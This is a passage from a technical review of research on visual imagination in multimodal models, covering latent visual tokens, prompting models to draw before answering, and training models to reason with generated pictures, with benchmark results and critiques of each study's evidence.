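To test the first link, the researchers gave Monet and LVR 100 questions from five benchmarks, gave Mirage its own maze problems, and compared the tokens that each model produced for different questions. The tokens were nearly the same, even between tasks as different as reading a table and finding an object in a photograph. They also grew more alike as the model generated more of them. LVR's were nearly identical by the second token and Monet's by the fifth, while Mirage's varied little at any point. Hidden states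 from ordinary text varied much more.

For the second link, the researchers replaced all of Monet's tokens, at every position and for every question, with one fixed vector.

| Benchmark | Monet's own tokens | One fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| V* | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| HR-Bench-4K | 71.1% | 70.1% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.9% | 46.2% |

All three benchmarks ask about details in photographs that remain available to the model, so they arguably don't require imagination. Mirage's results are more informative because imagining a maze does help with planning a path through it. Replacing Mirage's tokens with random noise lowered its accuracy only from 77.0% to 76.2%. Setting them close to zero lowered it to 35.5%, but the model had started repeating itself, which suggests that the unusual input disrupted its text generation rather than removed an image it needed.

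In the third test, the researchers checked whether Monet's tokens contain enough information to answer a question without the image. They collected tokens from V* questions and wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same parts of the photographs. If the tokens encoded a dog's collar, for example, they should help with a question about the collar's colour as well as one about its position. Given only the tokens, the model did worse than a model guessing from the text of the question. With the photograph, Monet got 76.7% right. Thirty questions is a small sample, but the result fits the other two tests.

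### Writing the imagined change as text

The same researchers then built CapImagine, which puts the imagined content into words. They started with Monet's training data, most of which is crops from photographs. Where an example zoomed in on part of an image, a vision-language model captioned that part. Where an example added lines or marks, the model described the change and what it revealed. After filtering out bad and ambiguous examples, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 17,000 of the original 125,000.

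CapImagine scored 85.9% on V*, compared with 83.3% for Monet. The CapImagine paper's introduction reports leads of 4.0 points on HR-Bench-8K and 4.9 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, but its main results table shows leads of 2.7 points (70.7% against 68.0%) and 7.9 points (54.8% against 46.9%). The 7.9-point lead also depends on the researchers' own run of Monet. Wang and colleagues had reported 55.5% for Monet on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which would put Monet slightly ahead.

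Some of CapImagine's advantage comes from cleaner data. When the researchers replaced every imagined description in the training set with a single placeholder token, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on V* but stayed at 74.1% on HR-Bench-4K. Cleaner data doesn't explain the whole advantage, because Monet did no better when they retrained it on the same 17,000 examples.

In a causal test of CapImagine, another model also rewrote the imagined text to point to a wrong answer. Accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%, so the text clearly affects the answer. But this test is much harsher than the test of Monet, because the rewritten text misleads the model, while a fixed vector only gives it no information. A fairer comparison would have replaced the text with irrelevant sentences of the same length.

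CapImagine is only a modest improvement on tasks that demand more imagination. It scored 40.7% on STARE, which includes folding cube nets and rotating shapes, compared with 35.3% for Monet and 36.7% for the original Qwen model. It averaged 20% on the hard puzzles in *Hyperphantasia* and Monet averaged 22%, both close to chance.

### Why models ignore their tokens

Monet and Mirage may ignore their tokens only because the tokens are bad. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested this on four systems, including LVR, Monet and their own LanteRn. They gave each model correct tokens, made by encoding the right helper image, but accuracy barely improved. LVR rose from 73% to 77% with the correct tokens, but reached 78% when they skipped its tokens altogether.

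Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data. If the helper image is a crop of the photograph, a model can get the same information from the photograph, so training does little to teach it to use the tokens. To test this, they retrained LanteRn on two kinds of problem in which the tokens should matter. In one, they hid the relevant part of the photograph, so that only the tokens contained it. In the other, the model is shown a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation, and has to pick the picture of another shape rotated in the same way. The helper image demonstrates the rotation.

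| Tokens at test time | Ordinary crops | Relevant part hidden | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Random noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| None: model trained with blank tokens | 79% | 59% | 34% |

The first column confirms that the tokens made no difference when they encoded ordinary crops. In the other two columns, the model clearly made use of the tokens when they were correct. A model with latent tokens can therefore reason through them if doing so helps it on the training data.

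But on the rotated shapes, the model got only 33% right when it had to generate its own tokens, while chance was 25%. It had learned to use a picture of the rotation but could not produce one. Its tokens were almost identical from one problem to the next, and they were no more similar to the correct tokens for the problem than to those for other problems. Viveiros and colleagues found that part of this collapse comes from errors that build up as the model feeds each imperfect token back into itself. Ray and colleagues may have avoided some of these errors by giving the model fixed tokens, which did better in their tests than tokens the model generated and fed back into itself.

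### Where the gains come from

If the tokens carry so little, the simplest explanation for the higher scores is training data. It accounts for most of Monet's gain on V*. CapImagine found further evidence by fine-tuning Qwen on Monet's full data with a placeholder token in place of each helper image. The resulting model roughly matched Monet without latent reasoning or reinforcement learning.

The extra computation from each latent token's forward pass is another possible explanation, but it doesn't explain much here. In most of the tests by Viveiros and colleagues, models did about as well without their tokens, and so without the extra passes. When Ray and colleagues skipped the warm-up stage and used the tokens purely as extra computation, their model scored 59.2% on BLINK, below the 61.4% from training on answers alone. A warm-up on text raised the score to 65.9%, and adding images raised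 it to 66.8%. On SAT-Real, which covers actions and movement in real images, adding images raised the score by over six points. These results are some of the better evidence that visual training of the tokens helps, but they don't show that the tokens hold a picture at test time.

Wang and colleagues found, however, that on benchmarks similar to its training data, Monet did worst when it had no latent tokens at all. This is compatible with the fixed-vector test, because removing the tokens also changes the format the model was trained on, while replacing them does not.

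Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, separated the tokens' format from their content. They built a system, MVH, whose tokens were trained on visual targets. Half of the targets summarised regions of the image, and half encoded the details most relevant to the question. MVH's tokens varied with the input, unlike Monet's. With reinforcement learning, MVH averaged 69.7% on four benchmarks of visual detail, compared with 67.6% for Monet.

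Yet the content of MVH's tokens hardly mattered either. Across MVH, Monet and a third system, ILVR, replacing the tokens changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Guo and colleagues also hid the image from MVH, which cut its accuracy from 84.5% to 22.8%. Giving it the tokens it had produced while the image was visible raised accuracy only to 27.6%. In another test, they gave the model tokens from a different question, sometimes one about the same photograph, and it rarely switched to that question's answer.

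The start and end markers mattered much more. Guo and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly only with latent tokens. With just the two markers and nothing in between, MVH and ILVR still got 78% to 100% of these right in most cases. When the researchers set the markers' vectors to zero, two of the six trained models lost around 60 points and got stuck generating latent tokens, while Monet was unaffected.

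For some of these models, then, the markers seem to work like a learned prompt, roughly equivalent to telling the model to look carefully. MVH and ILVR attended to a smaller part of the image while generating latent tokens than while answering. But forcing the same narrow attention onto random locations worked about as well, so it is less clear that they looked in the right place. All of this evidence comes from questions about photographs that the models could see in full, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that latent tokens may play a larger role in models with restricted access to the image.

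### Designs that make the tokens matter

Some newer methods restrict access in this way. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) gradually blocks the answer's access to the image and the question during training, until the answer depends entirely on the latent tokens. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* uses a similar bottleneck, but only in its first stage. It then restores direct access to the image, so the model may stop using its latent tokens.

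*UniVLR* (2026) replaces the written chain of thought with latent tokens, and its accuracy depends on them. Setting the tokens to zero lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2% on one part of HR-Bench-8K, but zeros can disrupt a model for other reasons, as they did in Mirage. Repeating the first token in place of all the later ones is a better test, and it lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 73.0% on the other part of the benchmark. The later tokens apparently contribute something that the first does not. Still, the model answered most questions correctly without them, and these questions were also about a visible photograph.

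A model can pass a causal test just by summarising its input. To count as imagination, its tokens have to represent something the input doesn't show, such as the next position of a falling domino. *Oddin* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It trains a unified multimodal model to reason in blocks of latent tokens, using the model's own image generation as the teacher. The model then draws the final state. In a task with a branching chain of dominoes, the blocks' attention moved along the chain and often ran one step ahead, to the dominoes about to fall. Hiding blocks from the last step affected the final image, so the model uses at least some of them. However, each task in this test had only 30 problems, and attention to a domino doesn't prove that the model has represented its fall.

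### What people can check

When a model reasons in four vectors of several thousand numbers each, nobody can see a mistake without further experiments, whereas anyone could see that a drawing of an unfolded sheet has three holes instead of four. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read their tokens, and suggest having the model write an explanation after them. A version that does this averaged 51.1% on the four benchmarks, about three points less than the version that answers directly. The explanation may not reveal much about the tokens, because training rewards the model for writing a plausible solution, whether or not it matches what the tokens contain.

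## Tests of models told to draw without being trained for it

In the simplest tests, researchers tell a model to draw before it answers, using either a model that can both read and make images or a vision-language model paired with an image generator. In most of these tests, drawing made no difference to accuracy or lowered it. Drawing clearly helped in one set of experiments, where people had mostly worked out in advance what the model should draw.

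Drawing can fail in several ways. Suppose a model has to count the holes the folded sheet will have when opened. If it requests a close-up of the folded sheet, that is an error of request, because the picture won't help however well the generator draws it. If it requests the opened sheet and the generator draws three holes instead of four, that is an error of image. If the picture correctly shows four holes and the model still answers "three", that is an error of interpretation.

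### Puzzles that take several moves

*MentisOculi* has five kinds of puzzle:

- Form Board: pick the pieces that together cover a silhouette without gaps or overlaps.
- Hinge Folding: turn the hinges in a chain of shapes until the chain matches a silhouette.
- Paper Fold: find the pattern of holes in a folded and punched sheet.
- Rush Hour: move vehicles forwards or backwards until a red one can leave a crowded car park.
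- Sliding Puzzle: put a scrambled photograph back together by moving the empty tile.

Each kind of puzzle has five levels of difficulty, from one step to five, with 30 puzzles per level. The researchers wanted puzzles that are easy to see and awkward to describe. In their version of Rush Hour, the vehicles stand at odd angles and off any grid, so a solver can't write "red car in row 3" as it could in the usual version.

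Gemini 3 Pro, which answered in text, did best. The other models didn't reliably beat chance even on one-step puzzles, except on Form Board, and at the hardest level every model was at chance or below. (Models can fall below chance by stopping early, because the chance score for Rush Hour and the Sliding Puzzle assumes six random moves.)

No kind of imagery reliably beat text. The image-making versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 often did worse than the text versions. The comparison is fairly clean for Gemini 2.5, because both sets of answers came from one model and were sorted by whether they contained pictures. The two versions of Gemini 3 are separate models, so they may differ in other ways too.

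The researchers compared every type of model on Rush Hour. Two video generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, never beat chance, even though the scoring ignored minor glitches. The researchers also trained a Qwen model on Rush Hour with Mirage's latent visual tokens. It averaged 57% across the five levels, compared with 59% for the same model trained to reason only in text.

People did much better. Five PhD students, including two of the paper's first authors, had 30 seconds for each Rush Hour puzzle and solved over 60% even at the hardest level. If we count only the answers they gave within five to ten seconds, their scores drop to about Gemini 3's. The sample is tiny, and the researchers chose it to show how well people can do rather than how well they usually do. The students also took longer on harder puzzles, whereas Gemini 3 used no more tokens at level five than at level three.

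To find out whether the models were bad at planning or at seeing, the researchers rewrote Rush Hour as text, giving the size of the car park, the position of the exit, and each vehicle's centre, size, angle and permitted direction of movement. People would find this version tedious because they would have to calculate every possible collision. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved it about as well as people solved the picture version. The models can therefore plan the moves, and their difficulty must lie in getting the layout from the picture or keeping track of it as things move. GPT-5.1 barely improved on the picture version when it reasoned more in words, even though it used about 13 times as many tokens at its high reasoning setting as at its low one.

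### Ordinary questions with a generated picture

Yu and colleagues tested drawing on a wider range of questions, about charts, small objects in photographs, logic puzzles, mathematics and spatial relations. A vision-language model first wrote a one- or two-sentence request for a picture that would make the question easier. An image generator drew the picture, and the model then answered using both the original and the new one. Yu and colleagues tested 13 pairs, combining each of three small open models with each of four generators and adding Gemini 3 Flash with Google's Nano-Banana.

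Accuracy fell in 106 of the 130 combinations of pair and task, so the average loss of 3.7 percentage points mentioned earlier was widespread. The largest losses, 21 points on average, were on the small objects in V*. In one example, the generated picture replaced a small blue stool with a large white one. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy without pictures on eight of the ten tasks, but it lost the most when it drew, 6.9 points on average, and did not improve on any task.

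The exception was a set of 105 questions about whether an object would fit in a given place. Accuracy rose for 12 of the 13 pairs, by up to 23.8 points, and stayed the same for Gemini. Yu and colleagues suggest that drawing helped because these questions are about a hypothetical scene, which a drawing can show. On the same benchmark's questions about the scene as it already is, accuracy fell for 12 of the 13 pairs.

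This fits the idea that imagination should help with things that aren't in view, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The smallest model gained the most, but it had scored 45.7% without a picture, which is below chance if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Drawing may partly have corrected a bias towards one answer. In a follow-up, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL 8B write a request for a picture and then answer either with or without the picture, which FLUX.1-Kontext generated. Qwen3-VL 8B got 64 questions right with the picture and 62 without. The same two models had gained 8.9 points in the main test.

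When Yu and colleagues made drawing optional, two Qwen models requested a picture on only 2% to 12% of questions, and their accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of their text-only accuracy. After ten rounds of edits to the same picture, accuracy on ERQA, a test of reasoning for robots, was three points higher than with no picture, but accuracy on charts and mathematics was slightly lower.

### Where the errors come in

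Yu and colleagues examined 10 to 20 failures from each benchmark they sampled and judged which step had gone wrong. They attributed 66% of the failures to the request, 28% to the image and 6% to the final inference. On charts and V*, the request was often right but the generator lost the fine detail. On spatial problems, puzzles and mathematics, however, 70% to 100% of the failures began with a bad request, commonly for a generic crop or zoom that left out what mattered.

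One test measured the harm from bad images by having Qwen3-VL 8B answer each V* question after the same request but with different pictures. The model scored 60.2% with no extra picture, 58.6% with a second copy of the original photograph, and 49.7% with a generated one. The second copy did little harm, so the problem was mostly what the generated picture showed, not having another picture to read.

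For 43 of these questions, the request was for a crop or zoom, which a program can make from the original pixels. The model answered 30 correctly with no extra picture, 31 with the real crop and 22 with the generated version. The last two scores differ by about 21 percentage points, though with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 37. Nearly all of the difference comes from the generated picture lowering accuracy, since the real crop added only one correct answer.

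The 6% figure probably understates how often models misread good pictures, because many of the pictures they draw are bad. Researchers can rule out bad drawings by giving the model a reference image instead. When Yu and colleagues did this for mazes, Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 49.8%, so it still got about half of them wrong. *ThinkMorph-SSL* describes a similar test on BAGEL, before any training in drawing. Forcing BAGEL to draw lowered its accuracy on 500 spatial questions from 47.4% to 41.2%, and replacing its drawings with correct ones raised it only to 42.0%.

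In *MentisOculi*, the effect of reference images depended on the puzzle. With them, the image-generating Gemini models scored far above both chance and their text versions on Form Board. On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, these models rose only to the level of their text versions, and on other puzzles they still didn't reliably beat chance. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which can't draw, gained more from the reference images than the models that can, so learning to generate pictures evidently doesn't teach a model to reason from them.

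*When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIRA, a benchmark of 546 problems with 936 intermediate pictures for reference. In one kind of problem, a die rolls across a board and the model has to add up the numbers on the die's underside after each roll. Given only the question and its image, no model reached 20% accuracy. Adding the intermediate pictures raised accuracy by an average of 33.7% in relative terms, but the starting scores were very low. GPT-5 went from 16.5% to 25.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 16.9% to 18.9%.

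Physics problems accounted for much of this gain. GPT-5's score on them rose from 29.9% to 53.7%. But a reference picture can contain part of the solution. If the question asks which way a charge will move, whoever drew the force arrows has already done some of the physics. MIRA therefore shows that correct pictures often help models, but not that a model could have produced them.

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score every step in 4,800 attempts by four models as 0, 0.5 or 1. The models specified highlights, lines, labels or crops on the original image, and a separate program rendered them. The models' average scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 for the relevance of the request, 0.59 to 0.63 for how faithfully the picture matched it, and 0.69 to 0.87 for using the picture afterwards.

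This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who blamed most failures on the request. The two groups probably judged requests by different standards. A request to zoom in on the right part of a diagram is relevant, so it would score well with Yan and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues would call it a bad request if the question needs an extra line in the diagram. Yu and colleagues also looked only at failures, and mostly at smaller models. The judge's scores are fairly rough, too. Two people who reviewed a sample fully agreed with only about 75% of its relevance scores and 70% of its faithfulness scores.

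### Whether models use what they draw

*MentisOculi* compared the moves that each unified model drew in its Rush Hour pictures with the moves it gave in text. The two should match if the model reasons with its pictures, but even among one-step puzzles, about half of those a model solved were solved in only one of the two. The pictures were right more often than the text at the easiest level and less often at every harder level. Gemini 3's image version was nearly twice as accurate in text as Gemini 2.5's, but its pictures and text differed more often in which puzzles they solved.

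Yan and colleagues tested the same thing by corrupting the pictures. Their 1,200 problems exclude any that a model could usually solve from a written caption alone. Each model answered them under four conditions: it reasoned in words, described drawings that were never made, received the drawings it requested, or received versions of them in which an image editor had altered the important evidence.

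| Model | Words only | Drawings described | Drawings shown | Corrupted drawings shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Only o3 did better with drawings than with words alone, and by just 0.3 points. But every model scored lower with corrupted drawings than with ordinary ones, so the drawings do affect their answers. The drop was largest on questions about objects in 3D scenes, where accuracy fell by about 14 points on average. Corruption also changed between a third and just over half of each model's answers, though some would probably have changed if the model had simply answered again.

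The drawings affect the models' answers, but mostly for the worse. Yan and colleagues compared each model's answers before and after it saw the drawing it had described. In the 3D scenes, badly rendered drawings spoiled more answers than they fixed, for a net loss of 9.3 points. Perfectly rendered drawings gave a net gain of only 0.3 points, so good rendering mainly prevented harm.

GPT-5.5's accuracy on geometry fell from 81% to 60% when it only had to describe drawings, then to 46% when it saw them. More than half of the loss therefore came from making the model plan its drawings in a fixed format.

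### Experiments in which drawing helped

Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Image Generation*, got much better results. They let a model write short programs that can crop and combine images and can also ask an image generator for any picture. The model sees the result, reasons about it, and can ask again. The prompt includes worked examples that demonstrate a strategy for each of six tasks:

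- To count objects partly hidden by a black square, remove the square and fill in what is behind it.
- To predict what a toy vehicle will hit, draw a line in the direction it is facing.
- To locate things in a room from two photographs, join them and draw a map of the room from above.
- To follow dashed lines from numbers to letters, make the lines solid.
- To judge which of two points is closer, draw a depth map.
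- To choose the missing piece of an object, complete the object and isolate the new part.

With Nano-Banana-Pro as the generator, all three models Singhi and colleagues tested did better on all six tasks when they drew than when they answered directly. On the dashed-line task, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 73.5% for GPT-5 and from 35.7% to 78.5% for Qwen-3.5-27B. They also compared drawing with Visual Sketchpad, an older system that gives the model specialised tools such as an object detector. Drawing usually did better, but Gemini 3.1 Pro judged depth correctly 99.2% of the time with Sketchpad's depth estimator and 94.6% of the time with generated depth maps.

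They then removed the worked examples, so Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose what to draw. They also had Gemini search for a strategy. In each of four rounds, it proposed five new prompts, and a program tested them on up to 100 problems with known answers. Gemini then received the best prompts so far, along with some successes and failures, and tried to improve the prompts.

| Task | No drawing | Drawing without a strategy | Drawing with a discovered strategy | Drawing with a strategy written by people |
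|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting hidden objects (error; lower is better) | 8.9% | 12.1% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| Predicting a collision | 60.3% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Combining two views of a room | 52.0% | 49.3% | 56.7% | 59.0% |
| Following dashed lines | 71.5% | 72.8% | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| Judging depth | 91.7% | 90.3% | 94.3% | 94.6% |

When Gemini drew without a strategy, it did slightly better on the dashed lines than it did without drawing, but worse on the other tasks, much as Yu and colleagues would have predicted. The strategies it discovered recovered most of the benefit on three tasks and some of it on the other two. Several closely resembled those people had written. Its strategy for the dashed lines also specified a different colour for each path, which slightly reduced accuracy because the generator sometimes got the colours wrong.

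A less capable model gained less from this process. With the strategy it discovered and a faster but weaker generator, Qwen-3.5-27B improved only from 42.1% to 44.8% on the dashed lines. With Gemini's strategy and the better generator, it reached 55.9%, far below the 78.5% it got with the strategy written by people.

Singhi and colleagues checked 120 of the pictures by hand and found that 75% matched what the model had asked for. The final answer was correct 87% of the time when the picture matched the request and 43% of the time when it didn't. Harder problems may produce both bad pictures and bad answers, so this doesn't prove that accurate pictures led to more correct answers.

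A better test replaced the generator with a program that returned the original image unchanged, and kept everything else the same, including the worked examples. Gemini's accuracy on the dashed lines fell from 89.0% to 77.5%, and its performance also fell on the other five tasks, so the generated pictures helped. But 77.5% is still six points above Gemini's score without any tools, so about a third of the original gain came from the prompts and the image-editing code.

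### Why the results disagree

Differences in strategy explain a lot of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues let the model write its own requests for pictures, and their results suggest that this hurt its performance. Pictures lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's accuracy on a set of spatial problems by 4.3 points when it wrote its own requests, but raised it by 2.2 points when the request was a fixed instruction written for the task. This also limits what Singhi and colleagues' best results can show about imagination, because people decided what the model should picture, which is a large part of imagining a solution. Gemini's discovered strategies are better evidence that a model can decide this itself, although the search for them needed dozens of solved examples of each task.

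The results also depend on the task. Making a dashed line solid only makes visible information easier to read, and most of Singhi and colleagues' tasks need only one or two pictures. Rush Hour needs a new picture after every move, and each picture depends on the last. In Singhi and colleagues' sample, 75% of the pictures were right. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance of getting five in a row right is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. *MentisOculi* describes such errors in Gemini 3's image version. Its pictures often followed the correct moves closely on easy puzzles, but on harder ones it added exits and made vehicles appear or vanish.

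A better generator helps, but isn't enough. Yu and colleagues used older or smaller generators than Nano-Banana-Pro. When Singhi and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-27B two open generators instead of Nano-Banana-Pro, drawing no longer helped it predict collisions or combine views of a room, even with strategies written by people. But Nano-Banana-Pro is the image version of Gemini 3 Pro, the model that did badly in *MentisOculi*. The generator was useful when it had a strategy, a single picture to draw and a separate model to read the picture, but not when it worked alone over a series of moves.

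The gains also depend on what the researchers compare drawing with. For a task that involved combining two views of a room, Singhi and colleagues generated ten pictures each time and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the most faithful. With a single picture, Gemini scored 51%, slightly below the 52% it got without drawing. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used a majority vote over 20 answers when the models didn't draw. But Gemini also chose the pictures for Qwen, whose accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.3%, so some of that gain may have come from a stronger model's judgement.

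OpenAI and Google have since released more capable models than their models in these tests, and there seems to be no published rerun of *MentisOculi* on them, so its low scores may well be out of date. It is less clear that newer models would gain more from drawing. GPT-5.5 is much newer than o3 and more accurate when reasoning in words, but drawing lowered its score by 5.6 points and did not lower o3's. A model that reasons better in words has less to gain from a picture and more to lose from a bad one, so the benefit of drawing may depend on whether image generators improve faster than the models that read their pictures.

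## Tests of models trained to draw while they reason

The models in the previous tests had not been trained to reason with their own drawings. Researchers get better results if they first train a model on thousands of solved problems that have a correct picture after each step. On several kinds of puzzle, models trained this way beat models trained to reason in words. But most of the test questions are new examples of the kinds of puzzle used in training, so the results are better evidence of particular skills than of a general ability to imagine.

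### Following moves on a grid

In *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration, which they called Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought (MVoT). They trained Anole-7B, a small open model that produces pictures as it does text, one token at a time. Each image token is an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of small visual patterns.

Ordinary next-token training looks only at the probability the model gives to the correct entry. If the correct pattern is dark blue, leaning towards red costs the model no more than leaning towards a slightly lighter blue. Li and colleagues therefore added a token discrepancy loss:

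L_D = Σᵢ Σₖ d(cᵢ, k) · Pᵢ(k)

Here cᵢ is the correct entry for the *i*-th image token, Pᵢ(k) is the probability the model gives to entry k, and d is the mean squared distance between the two entries' visual vectors. Suppose the distance from the correct pattern is 0.1 for the lighter blue and 2 for red. A model that gives 60% to the correct pattern, 30% to the lighter blue and 10% to red has a loss of 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.23. Swapping the last two probabilities raises the loss to 0.61, although ordinary training would give both cases the same loss.

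Li and colleagues used three tasks. In each, the model gets a picture of a grid and a list of moves, and must work out where the moves lead. One is a maze. In another, an agent picks up a printer and carries it to a table. In the third, FrozenLake, a character crosses a lake with holes in the ice. The model doesn't choose the moves, so the tasks test simulation without planning. MVoT writes each move and then draws the grid as it looks afterwards.

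| What the model learned to produce | Maze | Printer | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| Words, with the layout as coordinates | 97.9% | 98.1% | 61.5% |
| Words and pictures (MVoT) | 93.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Words and pictures, without the extra loss | 74.7% | 72.3% | 72.6% |

The model that reasoned in words did better than MVoT on two of the three tasks. It did poorly on the third, FrozenLake, where 91% of its mistakes came from giving the wrong position for a hole. Its accuracy fell from 94% on grids three squares wide to 39% on grids six squares wide, while MVoT's stayed above 83%. MVoT doesn't have to convert the holes into coordinates, because it can copy them from one picture to the next. A model that located the holes correctly might do as well on FrozenLake by reasoning in words as it would on the other two tasks.

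The bottom row suggests that picture quality matters. Without the extra loss, the share of maze moves the model drew correctly fell from 93% to 64%, and its answers got worse on all three tasks. Even with the loss, MVoT often redrew the background of the lake and missed the change it was supposed to show.

### Training BAGEL on words and pictures together

To test their theory of when pictures should help, Wu and colleagues trained BAGEL on seven tasks, which they call VisWorld-Eval. For each task, they prepared solutions in up to three forms: with no stated world state, with verbal states, and with pictures. For paper folding, the verbal states are two grids of symbols, one showing where the paper lies and the other the shape of the hole in each square. The table gives their reported scores for BAGEL after training with pictures.

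| Task | What the model has to do | Accuracy with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | Undo four folds and count the holes | 39.2% |
| Object manipulation | Add, remove or change objects in a scene, then say what is where | 66.6% |
| Ball tracking | Predict which hole a ball enters after bouncing off the walls | 57.6% |
| Cube views | Count the cubes of one colour on an unseen side of a stack | 76.8% |
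| Real rooms | Work out where things are from several photographs | 38.4% |
| Maze | Find a path through a five-by-five maze | 70.6% |
| Sokoban | Plan the moves that push a box onto a target | 39.3% |

BAGEL learns to write and draw from the same examples, with a loss that has one part for each:

L = −Σ log p(next word | everything so far) + 10 · Σ ‖v(noisy picture, t) − (ε − o)‖²

The first sum gets smaller as the model gives more probability to each correct word. In the second, *o* is the correct picture, ε is the noise mixed into it, and v is the direction a flow model predicts at each denoising step. Both predictions depend on all the earlier words and pictures. BAGEL therefore learns to draw the next state from its reasoning so far, and to write the next step using that picture.

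On three of the tasks, Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and training raises the probability of the words in the attempts that score above the group's average. The reward trains only the words, and a penalty keeps the model's pictures close to those it learned to make earlier. Accuracy rose for every form of reasoning, and reasoning with pictures remained the most accurate. Training the words alone may have helped a model that draws by improving simple verbal skills, such as counting the holes, because Wu and colleagues found that weakness in these skills had limited its scores.

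### Where the pictures helped

Pictures clearly helped with paper folding, object manipulation, ball tracking and cube views. An AI-written summary of the paper by Wu and colleagues gives some of the scores for comparison. On paper folding, BAGEL got 21.1% with no stated world state, 27.4% with verbal states and 39.2% with pictures. On object manipulation, it got 40.0% with no stated state and 66.6% with pictures, and on cube views, 60.2% with text and 76.8% with pictures. (The summary gets the name of one tested model wrong, so its text scores are less certain than the picture scores, which match the researchers' own.)

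BAGEL may have done better with pictures than in words because its training as an image generator had made it worse at reasoning in words. Wu and colleagues checked this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has the same underlying language model but can't draw, on the same written solutions. It did about as well as BAGEL did in words, and worse than BAGEL did with pictures.

They did not test verbal descriptions of the state on object manipulation or ball tracking, because they thought models would struggle to read exact coordinates and do the arithmetic without tools. But a short program could calculate the bounces, as it could the paths of the thrown balls in *Hyperphantasia*, so the comparison leaves out a strong competitor. The results on these two tasks therefore show that drawing the state works better than leaving it unstated, but not that it works better than describing it well.

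Training with pictures also took fewer examples on paper folding, where BAGEL needed less than a quarter as many to match the accuracy it reached with verbal states. This fits Wu and colleagues' hypothesis that models learn more about folding from images than from text. In one of their sample solutions, the text describes a reflection wrongly but the picture shows the partly unfolded sheet correctly, so the picture evidently relies on knowledge that the text lacks. However, an example with several pictures gives a model much more to learn from than one with a few grids of symbols, so training with pictures may not reduce the total amount of data or computation.

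For the cube stacks, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the imagined view was right. More than half of the generated pictures had the correct shape, while the verbal grids were almost never right. However, a program checked the grids for matching text, while Gemini 3 Pro compared the pictures with the correct views, which may have been more forgiving. About half of the questions also asked for the side opposite one the model could already see. Opposite sides have mirror-image outlines, so a model that could only mirror a picture would get about half the shapes right. Mirroring is still a useful ability, and the verbal version apparently lacked it.

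The difference in answers was much smaller than the difference in views. With stacks six cubes wide, larger than any in the training data, pictures raised accuracy by only about ten points. The questions are multiple choice and ask how many cubes of a colour might be visible, so a model can often answer correctly from a wrong view. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers measured accuracy after reinforcement learning and the correctness of the views before it.)

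### Why mazes did not need pictures

Pictures made no clear difference on mazes or Sokoban. On mazes, BAGEL did slightly better when it stated no positions. In *World Models and Human-like Reasoning*, a talk about the experiments, Wu (2026) attributes this to how easily words can track the state of a maze, which is just a pair of coordinates, and to how commonly people write such puzzles in coordinates. Results from larger models support this for Sokoban, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 99.3% by answering in text, with no special training.

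A model that solves a maze without stating any positions must still represent its position somehow. To look for such a representation, Wu and colleagues trained BAGEL on solutions in which a placeholder replaced every coordinate, as in "I will follow this path until I reach [masked]". For each layer, they trained a probe to predict the row and column from the model's hidden state at each placeholder.

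In a five-by-five maze, guessing gets each of these right 20% of the time. The probe did no better than that on a copy of BAGEL with random weights. It did better on the released BAGEL, and was almost perfect after BAGEL had trained on the masked solutions, even though these never gave a coordinate. The probe worked best on the middle layers. The last layers are probably specialised for choosing the next word.

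The copy with random weights is an important control because a probe can sometimes compute an answer from the input information left in the hidden state, even if the model hasn't. The probe couldn't do this with the random copy, so BAGEL must have computed the positions, though it may not use them to choose its next move.

### Learning from pictures, then answering without them

Someone has to design all these training pictures, and the model learns to imitate what that person considered useful. *SelfThinker* (Chen and Huang, 2026) describes the templates that ThinkMorph's developers used to make theirs: a red box around the target in a search problem, the shortest route drawn on a map, or a highlighted region of a chart. The developers then trained BAGEL on solutions that each contain one such picture. Wu and colleagues used Zebra-CoT, a dataset of solutions that alternate words and pictures,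 for their object manipulation task.

Chen and Huang wanted a model to find out for itself which pictures are useful. They started from ThinkMorph and had it make six attempts at each problem, with one drawing per attempt. A frozen copy of the model then scored each drawing *v* by how much it changed the probability of the correct answer:

u(v) = log p(answer | problem, v) − log p(answer | problem)

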